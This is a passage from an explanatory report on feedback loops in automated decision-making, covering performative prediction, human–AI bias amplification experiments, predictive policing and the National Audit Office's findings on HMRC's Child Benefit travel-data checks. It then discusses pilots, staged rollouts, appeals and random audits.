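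If the factor is 1 or more, retraining may never settle. For example, if every driver obeys the traffic app, a forecast of an empty road causes a jam, the next forecast of a jam leaves the road empty, and the cycle repeats. Later work has found more ways to reach stability. Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, show that retraining settles in more cases when it also uses data from earlier rounds. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a broad class of continuously learning methods becomes stable.

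A stable model can still be harmful. In the loan example, the bank's final prediction is exactly right, but 4 of every 10 defaults happen only because of the interest the bank charged. An auditor who compared predictions with outcomes would find no error. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, since the data they produce never contradict them. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which retraining settles on the worst possible model, once the model's effect on the data is counted. Perdomo (2025) proves in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that accurate predictions are always possible despite such effects, but are often undesirable. The bank's remedy is to look at what would have happened at a different interest rate, which past defaults alone can't show.

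### Bias passing between people and AI

A system's output can also change the people whose judgements later become training data. To test this, Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, showed 50 people sets of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Half the sets were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53 percent of the time.

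The researchers trained a neural network on these answers and showed its judgements to a new group of people. In a separate chain, people took the network's place. They saw the first group's answers and then judged some sets themselves, and a third group saw their judgements. The table gives the share of "more sad" answers:

| | Chain with AI | Chain of people |
|---|---|---|
| First group | 53% | 53% |
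| Network, or second group of people | 65% | 55% |
| Third group, before seeing others' answers | 50% | 51% |
| Third group, while seeing them | 56% | 51% |

In the AI chain, the third group's bias rose over time to 61 percent in the last of six blocks. People gave these answers before they saw the network's judgement of the same faces, so they had learned the bias and weren't just copying. In the human chain, the second group was not significantly more biased than the first, and the third group learned no bias.

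The network exaggerated the bias because the first group's answers were noisy. The best way to predict tosses of a coin that lands heads 53 percent of the time is to say heads every time, which turns a small imbalance into a complete one. A network trained on random answers, 53 percent of them "more sad", did the same. When the researchers trained it on correct answers with only 3 percent switched to "more sad", its bias stayed at 3 percent. A model that learns from inconsistent officials may therefore be more biased than they are, even as it removes their noise.

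In this task, people also deferred more to judgements they believed came from an AI, unlike in the experiment with real and computer-generated faces. When they disagreed with the network, they changed their answer 33 percent of the time if they knew it was an AI and 17 percent if they thought it was a person. When they disagreed with human judgements, they changed their answer 32 percent of the time if the judgements were labelled as an AI's and 11 percent if they were labelled as a person's.

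Still, the experiment tested only one round of the feedback loop. The third group ended up less biased than the network, and nobody trained a second network on their answers to see whether the error would keep growing. The first group's bias had also shrunk with practice. In another task, an accurate algorithm improved people's own estimates of how many dots were moving to the right, so the same process can also spread good judgement.

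Newer experiments support parts of this account. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments in which 782 people chose character traits for strangers based on photographs. Advice presented as coming from an AI increased gender stereotyping when it followed the stereotypes. Advice that contradicted them removed or reversed the bias, but people followed it less readily. Participants could see the advice as they chose, so these experiments measure immediate influence more than lasting change.

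Vicente and Matute did test people after the advice had stopped, though only within the same session. In the first of their 2026 experiments, people without a warning misclassified 29 percent of the tissue samples on which the AI was biased. Once the AI was off, they still misclassified 19 percent of such samples, compared with 3 percent of equally clear samples of the opposite kind. The bias therefore continued after the advice stopped but had begun to fade, as it would in the simple model with $g$ below 1.

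The nearest thing to field evidence is a case study by Kwong and colleagues, which Vicente and Matute describe. A group of clinicians unintentionally changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing a model's predictions. Retraining the model on their later decisions would have completed the feedback loop, but the case as described includes only the change in the clinicians' decisions.

### What automation adds to old loops

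These feedback loops existed in policing before forecasting software. An officer who made arrests on a street last month has a reason to go back, and will probably make more arrests by doing so. Lum and Isaac note that human analysts often used the same records to plan patrols, and that this often led to discrimination too.

Software can repeat this loop faster. Suppose the crime rate is 10 percent in area A and 11 percent in area B, and a police captain redraws the patrol map once a year, using only the crimes found the year before. After two years, area B would get 55 percent of patrols. A program that redrew the map every month, using only the previous month's finds, would give area B 91 percent over the same period.

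A single model also removes differences between officials that can correct an error by accident. If most loan officers consider self-employed people bad risks but one in ten lends to them anyway, the bank eventually sees that they repay. If a model refuses them all, the bank gets no such evidence. The inconsistency that makes individual decisions unfair can therefore help an institution learn, although approving some applicants at random would be more reliable than depending on officers who disagree with their colleagues.

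Correcting crime data for the effect of patrolling requires knowing how many patrols went to each area. Software that assigns patrols can log this automatically, but a sergeant who sends officers out on a hunch may leave no record.

*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) simulated policing in Baltimore to compare PredPol, a predictive system, with hot-spot policing, an older method that sends patrols to places where past crimes cluster. Both produced feedback loops over 300 simulated days. Bias grew faster with PredPol, but PredPol was still fairer and more accurate on average. It would eventually lose that advantage if its bias kept growing faster.

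## How pilots, monitoring and appeals stop errors from growing

A flawed rule goes on producing errors, growing or not, until somebody corrects it. Correction takes five steps:

1. Someone notices that decisions are going wrong.
2. Someone traces them to the rule that produced them.
3. A person with the authority to stop the rule does so.
4. The agency finds the people it has already wronged and repairs their cases.
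5. The agency tests the corrected rule before using it widely.

If any step is missing, the rule stays in place or the people it harmed get no remedy. The Dutch tax authority took years to notice whom its risk model selected. The Post Office treated each shortfall as a subpostmaster's theft instead of tracing it to Horizon. Australian tribunal members traced wrong debts to Robodebt's averaging, but they could decide only the case in front of them. An untested fix may also fail, as when the Dutch authority removed citizenship from its model but left in another input linked to nationality.

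Repairing old cases can take the longest. Britain's Carer's Allowance pays £86.45 a week to unpaid carers who earn less than a set limit. Tens of thousands went over the limit without realising, and the Department for Work and Pensions demanded large sums back. An independent review found that widespread faults in the system were more to blame than the carers, according to Centre for Care's *Accountability and action at last for unpaid carers with Carer’s Allowance overpayments* (2026). One fault was the official guidance on averaging fluctuating earnings, which the UK government accepts did not reflect the law. The guidance was in use from 2015 to 2025, more than twice as long as Robodebt ran.

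The UK government plans to review over 200,000 of these cases and expects to reduce, cancel or refund the debts of about 25,000 carers. It must still carry out the other reviews, about seven in eight, which will probably change nothing. In a statement published by UK Parliament in April 2026, seven months after the guidance changed, ministers were still setting out how the reassessment would work.

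### The child benefit pilot

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), Britain's tax authority, pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. It recently tried to find claimants who had moved abroad, and most of what is known about that attempt comes from *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), an investigation by the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog.

Parents generally have to live in the UK to get Child Benefit. But HMRC can start paying when a child is born and have no further contact with the family until the child turns 16, so it may not find out that they have emigrated. HMRC asked the Home Office, which holds the passenger details that airlines send before a flight, to look for claimants who seemed to have been out of the country for at least 12 weeks. The Home Office did this by matching data, without machine learning.

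HMRC knew that the data recorded plans to travel, and that a passenger who missed a flight could still appear to have left. One family came under suspicion after they missed a flight because their child had a seizure at the departure gate, according to The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume*.

The pilot ran from March to December 2024 and began with a random sample of 200,000 claimants. The Home Office returned 4,262 matches. HMRC dropped 79 of them for reasons such as the claimant's death. Experienced staff then searched the payroll tax records for signs that the others still had a job in Britain, and cleared 527 of them. HMRC stopped the payments of the remaining 3,656 at once and asked them to prove that they lived in the UK.

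It found 61 percent of these claimants ineligible and estimated that the pilot had prevented about £15 million in wrong payments. It forecast savings of £14 for every pound spent on the full scheme, whereas the government usually expects at least £3. But 1,411 eligible claimants had temporarily lost their payments.

### Three changes before the rollout

By the time HMRC extended the scheme in August 2025, it had hired temporary staff because the experienced staff it had planned to use weren't available in time. It thought the payroll check was too difficult for the temporary staff, so it had moved the check to the end of the process, after payments had stopped.

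It also replaced the pilot's 14 questions with 73 for anyone who had travelled to the European Economic Area, which is the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. Nobody had tested the longer form. Finally, the Home Office search went back five years instead of 12 months. HMRC hadn't planned this and discovered it only after the rollout had begun. The share of claimants who matched had barely changed, so nothing had looked odd. The longer search made HMRC more likely to question a family about an absence from before their child was born.

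At a workshop in May 2025, staff agreed to move the payroll check and lengthen the form. No senior official was in charge of the scheme, and nobody formally assessed the risks. In July a cross-government board relied on the pilot when it approved wider data sharing, without knowing that HMRC had decided to change the process. HMRC considered the changes an internal matter. The board told the auditors it would expect to hear about major changes of this kind.

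HMRC also told the auditors that staff, not software, decided on each suspension. But those staff were no longer looking at payroll records first.

### How many suspensions were wrong

The National Audit Office compared the results of the two stages as they stood in April 2026:

| | Pilot | First rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Confirmed ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
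| Cleared by the payroll check | 527 (13%) | 5,327 (22%) |
| Confirmed eligible in other ways | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Still undecided | 0 | 628 (3%) |
| Eligible claimants whose payments stopped | 1,411 | 14,156 |

The delayed payroll check can't explain the fall from 54 to 38 percent, because both columns count the people it cleared. HMRC's explanation is that, once problems emerged, it let people confirm by phone that they lived in the UK, without sending documents. The auditors thought this had probably made it easier to pass. If so, some of the people HMRC cleared may live abroad, in which case fewer than 14,156 suspensions were mistakes. HMRC also said that its later payroll check was less thorough and favoured claimants.

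The longer search period may also have contributed, since someone who spent part of 2021 abroad has had plenty of time to come back. Some of the clearest mistakes were in Northern Ireland, where people often fly out from Belfast, return through Dublin and drive home across a border where nobody records them. Marks (2026), a letter to MPs from HMRC's chief executive, reports that 744 of the 826 people investigated in Northern Ireland were eligible. Excluding all 826 would raise the overall share of ineligible claimants by only about one percentage point.

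The missing check matters more for the last row of the table. Checking payroll records first could have spared up to 5,327 people a suspension, or 38 percent of the eligible claimants who lost payments. The other 8,829 would still have had to prove where they lived. Payroll records don't cover people who are self-employed or have no job, so restoring the check could only be part of the remedy.

### From the first letters to the pause

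HMRC started slowly, with about 2,000 enquiries in the first seven weeks, and then sped up. These are some of its weekly figures:

| Week starting (2025) | New enquiries | Calls from claimants | Calls per 100 open enquiries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 August | 312 | 85 | 10 |
| 8 September | 268 | 141 | 8 |
| 15 September | 1,438 | 132 | 4 |
| 29 September | 3,607 | 1,131 | 13 |
| 13 October | 4,599 | 2,156 | 13 |
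| 20 October | 5,240 | 2,798 | 13 |
| 27 October | 743 | 3,205 | 16 |

Managers had expected more calls as they sent more letters, so the increase didn't alarm them at first. Calls per open enquiry are a fairer measure, but this had already reached 10 per 100 in August, when hardly anyone was worried. HMRC also watched complaints about Child Benefit as a whole, and those hadn't increased. None of these numbers measured how many of the people losing money were entitled to it.

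HMRC realised in mid-October that dropping the payroll check had brought eligible people into its enquiries, as the Treasury minister Dan Tomlinson told Parliament in *Child Benefit* (2026). Journalists and MPs were raising the matter at about the same time. Yet HMRC opened 9,839 enquiries, about two fifths of the total, in the two weeks from 13 October. It stopped opening them at the end of the month.

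The auditors say that HMRC made its changes within two to four weeks of the problems emerging. That is fast compared with Robodebt's four years of warnings. By mid-November HMRC had run the payroll check on the open cases and restored 5,327 payments automatically. It apologised, gave people four more weeks to reply, and offered compensation to anyone who could show financial loss or distress. It had resolved the cases of 76 percent of the eligible claimants by mid-November and 93 percent by the end of December, which left about 1,000 people waiting into the new year. HMRC couldn't tell the auditors how long the average claimant had gone without money.

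Early results were a poor guide. According to Marks's letter, only 8 percent of the cases closed by the end of December had gone against the claimant. By late July the figure was 39 percent. Eligible people had good reason to answer quickly, but many of the people HMRC later judged ineligible never answered, and their cases took months to close. Some of these people may have missed the letters.

HMRC first underestimated the share of wrong suspensions, then overestimated it. In an internal document obtained by The Detail, HMRC expected 64 percent of the suspensions to prove correct. In January 2026, it told MPs that it had restored payments to 17,048 people, or 71 percent, as reported in Civil Service World's *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error*. In March, it revised the share of wrong suspensions down to about 60 percent.

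### The restart

When HMRC restarted the checks in March 2026, it capped new enquiries at 50 a week. It checked payroll records first, and stopped payments only if a claimant failed to reply within a month. The travel data now included ferries and the Channel Tunnel, and HMRC left out people from Northern Ireland who had travelled to Ireland. A separate team reviewed how every case was handled, and staff phoned claimants to find out whether they had understood the letters. In the second half of April, HMRC raised the cap to 100 a week.

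By 27 July HMRC had opened almost 4,100 new enquiries, more than twice as many as it would have opened at 100 a week. It had closed only about 650, and found almost half of those claimants ineligible. HMRC was therefore expanding before it knew how most cases would end. This is less dangerous than it was in 2025, because people now keep their payments while they have a chance to reply.

The first rollout saved an estimated £60 million, less than half of the £128 million HMRC had assumed for the year. The shortfall came mostly from the pause. Each ineligible claim saved about £6,500, slightly more than forecast, but HMRC found fewer than half as many as planned. Marks expects the savings over five years to be lower than the £350 million announced in 2024. To make up some of the difference, HMRC is considering a longer search period again, this time with a safeguard against counting absences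 from before the claim began.

No one knows yet whether the scheme reduces the total loss. The National Audit Office's *HM Revenue & Customs 2025-26* (2026), published in November, puts fraud and error in Child Benefit at £270 million, the same as the year before. Marks doesn't expect to see an effect until the accounts for 2027–28.

The National Audit Office nonetheless told HMRC to keep trying new approaches. That seems right, since the pilot had found many ineligible claims that the old methods missed, and the worst problems came from changes HMRC made afterwards. It also recommended that HMRC reassess the risks whenever it can't get the staff it planned for, and measure what claimants go through as well as how much fraud it finds.

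### Releasing a system in stages

The benefit of a cap is easy to calculate:

$$\text{wrong decisions} = \text{error rate} \times \text{cases per week} \times \text{weeks until someone stops it}$$

Suppose an agency decides 60 percent of cases wrongly and takes four weeks to notice. At 2,400 cases a week, it makes 0.6 × 2,400 × 4 = 5,760 wrong decisions in that time, compared with 120 at 50 cases a week.

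This assumes that errors take equally long to notice at either speed. Suppose instead that one wronged person in 20 complains, and that managers react only after 100 complaints. They will then react after 2,000 wrong decisions at either speed. Reaching that number takes about ten days at 2,400 cases a week and 67 weeks at 50 a week, but the slower release wrongs just as many people. A small release helps only if somebody examines the cases as they come in.

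HMRC's rollout in 2025 had a small first stage, but the department didn't use it to look for mistakes. If its first 2,000 enquiries were wrong as often as the rest, it had stopped the payments of about 1,200 eligible claimants by mid-September. If it had checked some of those cases before speeding up, it could have spared most of the other 13,000 eligible claimants.

Going slowly also costs money. At 50 a week, HMRC would have needed more than nine years for its 23,794 enquiries, and people living abroad would have kept receiving the benefit in the meantime. An agency could start at 50 a week and double the number every four weeks as long as the results looked sound, passing 2,400 a week after 24 weeks. Four weeks per stage is probably too short for a scheme like HMRC's, because so many cases took months to settle.

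### What a pilot without mistakes can prove

Suppose an agency tries a new system on 300 cases and finds no mistakes. The true error rate could still be above zero, since luck alone can produce a clean pilot. If the error rate is $p$, the chance of no mistakes in $n$ cases is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance at 5 percent gives the highest error rate that a clean pilot leaves reasonably possible:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

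Under the rule of three, an agency whose pilot finds no errors can be 95 percent confident that the true error rate is below about 3 divided by the number of cases in the pilot. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 cases without an error, the limit is 1 percent, which still allows for up to 1,000 wrong decisions in the next 100,000 cases. To bring that down to 100, the agency would need a pilot of 3,000 cases without an error.

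The rule works only if the pilot cases are a random sample of the later ones and somebody would recognise a mistake. If one home care applicant in 1,000 is an amputee, a random pilot of 300 has a 74 percent chance of including none. The pilot would then not reveal a scoring sheet that fails every amputee. Testers can add unusual cases, but only those they think of.

A pilot also tests only the process that people followed in it. HMRC's sample was random and very large, but experienced staff checked payroll records first, looked back 12 months and sent a short form. The results were therefore little guide to a process with temporary staff, no payroll check, a five-year search and 73 questions. An agency that changes its staff, data or forms after a pilot should go back to a small number of cases, however good the earlier results were.

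### Why appeals alone mislead

People who suffer from a mistake have a reason to report it, so appeals might seem to make staged releases less important. An error in software is more likely to come to light than an official's error because it wrongs more people. Suppose each wronged person has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of winning an appeal. A flawed program that wrongs 5,000 people then has a 99.3 percent chance ($1 - 0.999^{5000}$) of leading to at least one successful appeal. For an official who misreads a rule and wrongs 100 people, the chance is 9.5 percent ($1 - 0.999^{100}$).

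If 50 officials each wronged 100 people, there would also be 5,000 victims, and again at least one would almost certainly win an appeal. But each win would expose only one official's mistake. With about five wins on average, at least 45 of the 50 officials would typically escape notice. A single win against the program could lead to the correction of all 5,000 cases.

For a successful appeal to help everyone affected by the same error, someone at the agency has to check whether the same rule decided other cases. If a faulty rule decided 5,000 cases and staff correct only the files of the five people who win appeals, the other 4,995 are no better off. The agency then loses a program's advantage, which is that one correction can fix every case. In Robodebt, the Australian agency corrected only the files of people who won their appeals.

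The 99 percent figure also depends on people appealing independently of one another. If the decision letter leaves out the reason, all 5,000 may not realise they have a case.

Appeal rates vary with the kind of mistake. A parent notices at once when a monthly payment stops. In HMRC's pilot, claimants later overturned about 14 percent of the findings that they were ineligible, according to The Detail. A disabled man who gets 24 hours of care a week instead of 30 may never learn that he was entitled to more. Hardly anyone appeals when they are paid too much.

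A low number of complaints is weak evidence that a system works. HMRC told the auditors that complaints and compensation had remained low. By April 2026 it had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, about one in 280 of the eligible claimants whose payments it had stopped.

### Random audits, exploration and outside audits

In a random audit, auditors recheck a random sample of decided cases, whether or not anyone has complained. This reveals both wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals, and gives an estimate of how common they are. HMRC could have detected a large rise in errors with a small audit. In its pilot, 39 percent of the people whose payments stopped were eligible. If that share had risen to 59 percent by August 2025, a random sample of 100 cases would, 19 times out of 20, have given a figure between about 49 and 69 percent, clearly above the pilot's. Even checking payroll records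 alone, which needs no reply from anyone, would have identified about 22 people out of 100 who seemed to be working in Britain.

Random audits are much worse at finding rare mistakes than common ones. If a rule fails one person in 1,000, an audit of 1,000 cases has a 37 percent chance of missing the problem, and reviewers who find a single wrong file may take it for a slip rather than a fault in the rule. The affected person is more likely to explain what is wrong with the rule when they appeal. It makes sense to use audits to measure how common errors are and appeals to find the unusual ones.

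Neither solves the problem of selective labels. To solve it, an organisation has to approve or check some cases that its rule would pass over, as a lender does when it approves a few applicants at random. HMRC opened enquiries into fewer than 2 percent of the claimants in its pilot sample, so it learned little about families abroad who were missing from the travel data. To learn more, it would have to check some families that had not been flagged.

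The lender risks its own money when it explores, but HMRC would be asking innocent parents for bank statements, so it should at least keep paying them during the check. Hedden and Raghavan's 2026 work on hiring supports exploration with mathematical models and simulations, which leave out such burdens.

An outside audit depends less on an agency's willingness to find fault with itself. The National Audit Office could read HMRC's internal papers, interview its officials and watch staff process cases. But its fieldwork began in February 2026, more than three months after HMRC had paused. It didn't review individual claims or test the quality of the travel data, and the results it compared came from HMRC's unaudited records. If HMRC wrongly cleared people or wrongly ruled against them, the auditors' percentages include those errors.

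Outsiders with far less access reacted sooner. In October 2025, after questions from journalists, benefits advisers asked HMRC whether it was checking people against flight records. HMRC had held one online meeting with advice groups that January, and nobody kept minutes. The Detail reports that when HMRC later showed advisers its new letters, one adviser suggested asking claimants whether they had travelled. The form HMRC introduced in 2026 provides for people who didn't travel as planned.

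A pilot can show whether correcting a model has removed its bias. The City of Amsterdam's Smart Check model used 15 pieces of data to pick out welfare applications for an official to investigate. According to the Rainforest Journalism Fund, tests revealed biased results, so the city revised the model and piloted it on real applications. Some biases remained, including one against women, and the city abandoned the system. It lost the time and money it had spent, but the pilot kept the remaining bias from affecting the rest of Amsterdam's applicants. In response to a public records request, the city also gave several versions of the model, with data on real applicants, to reporters from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper *Trouw*.
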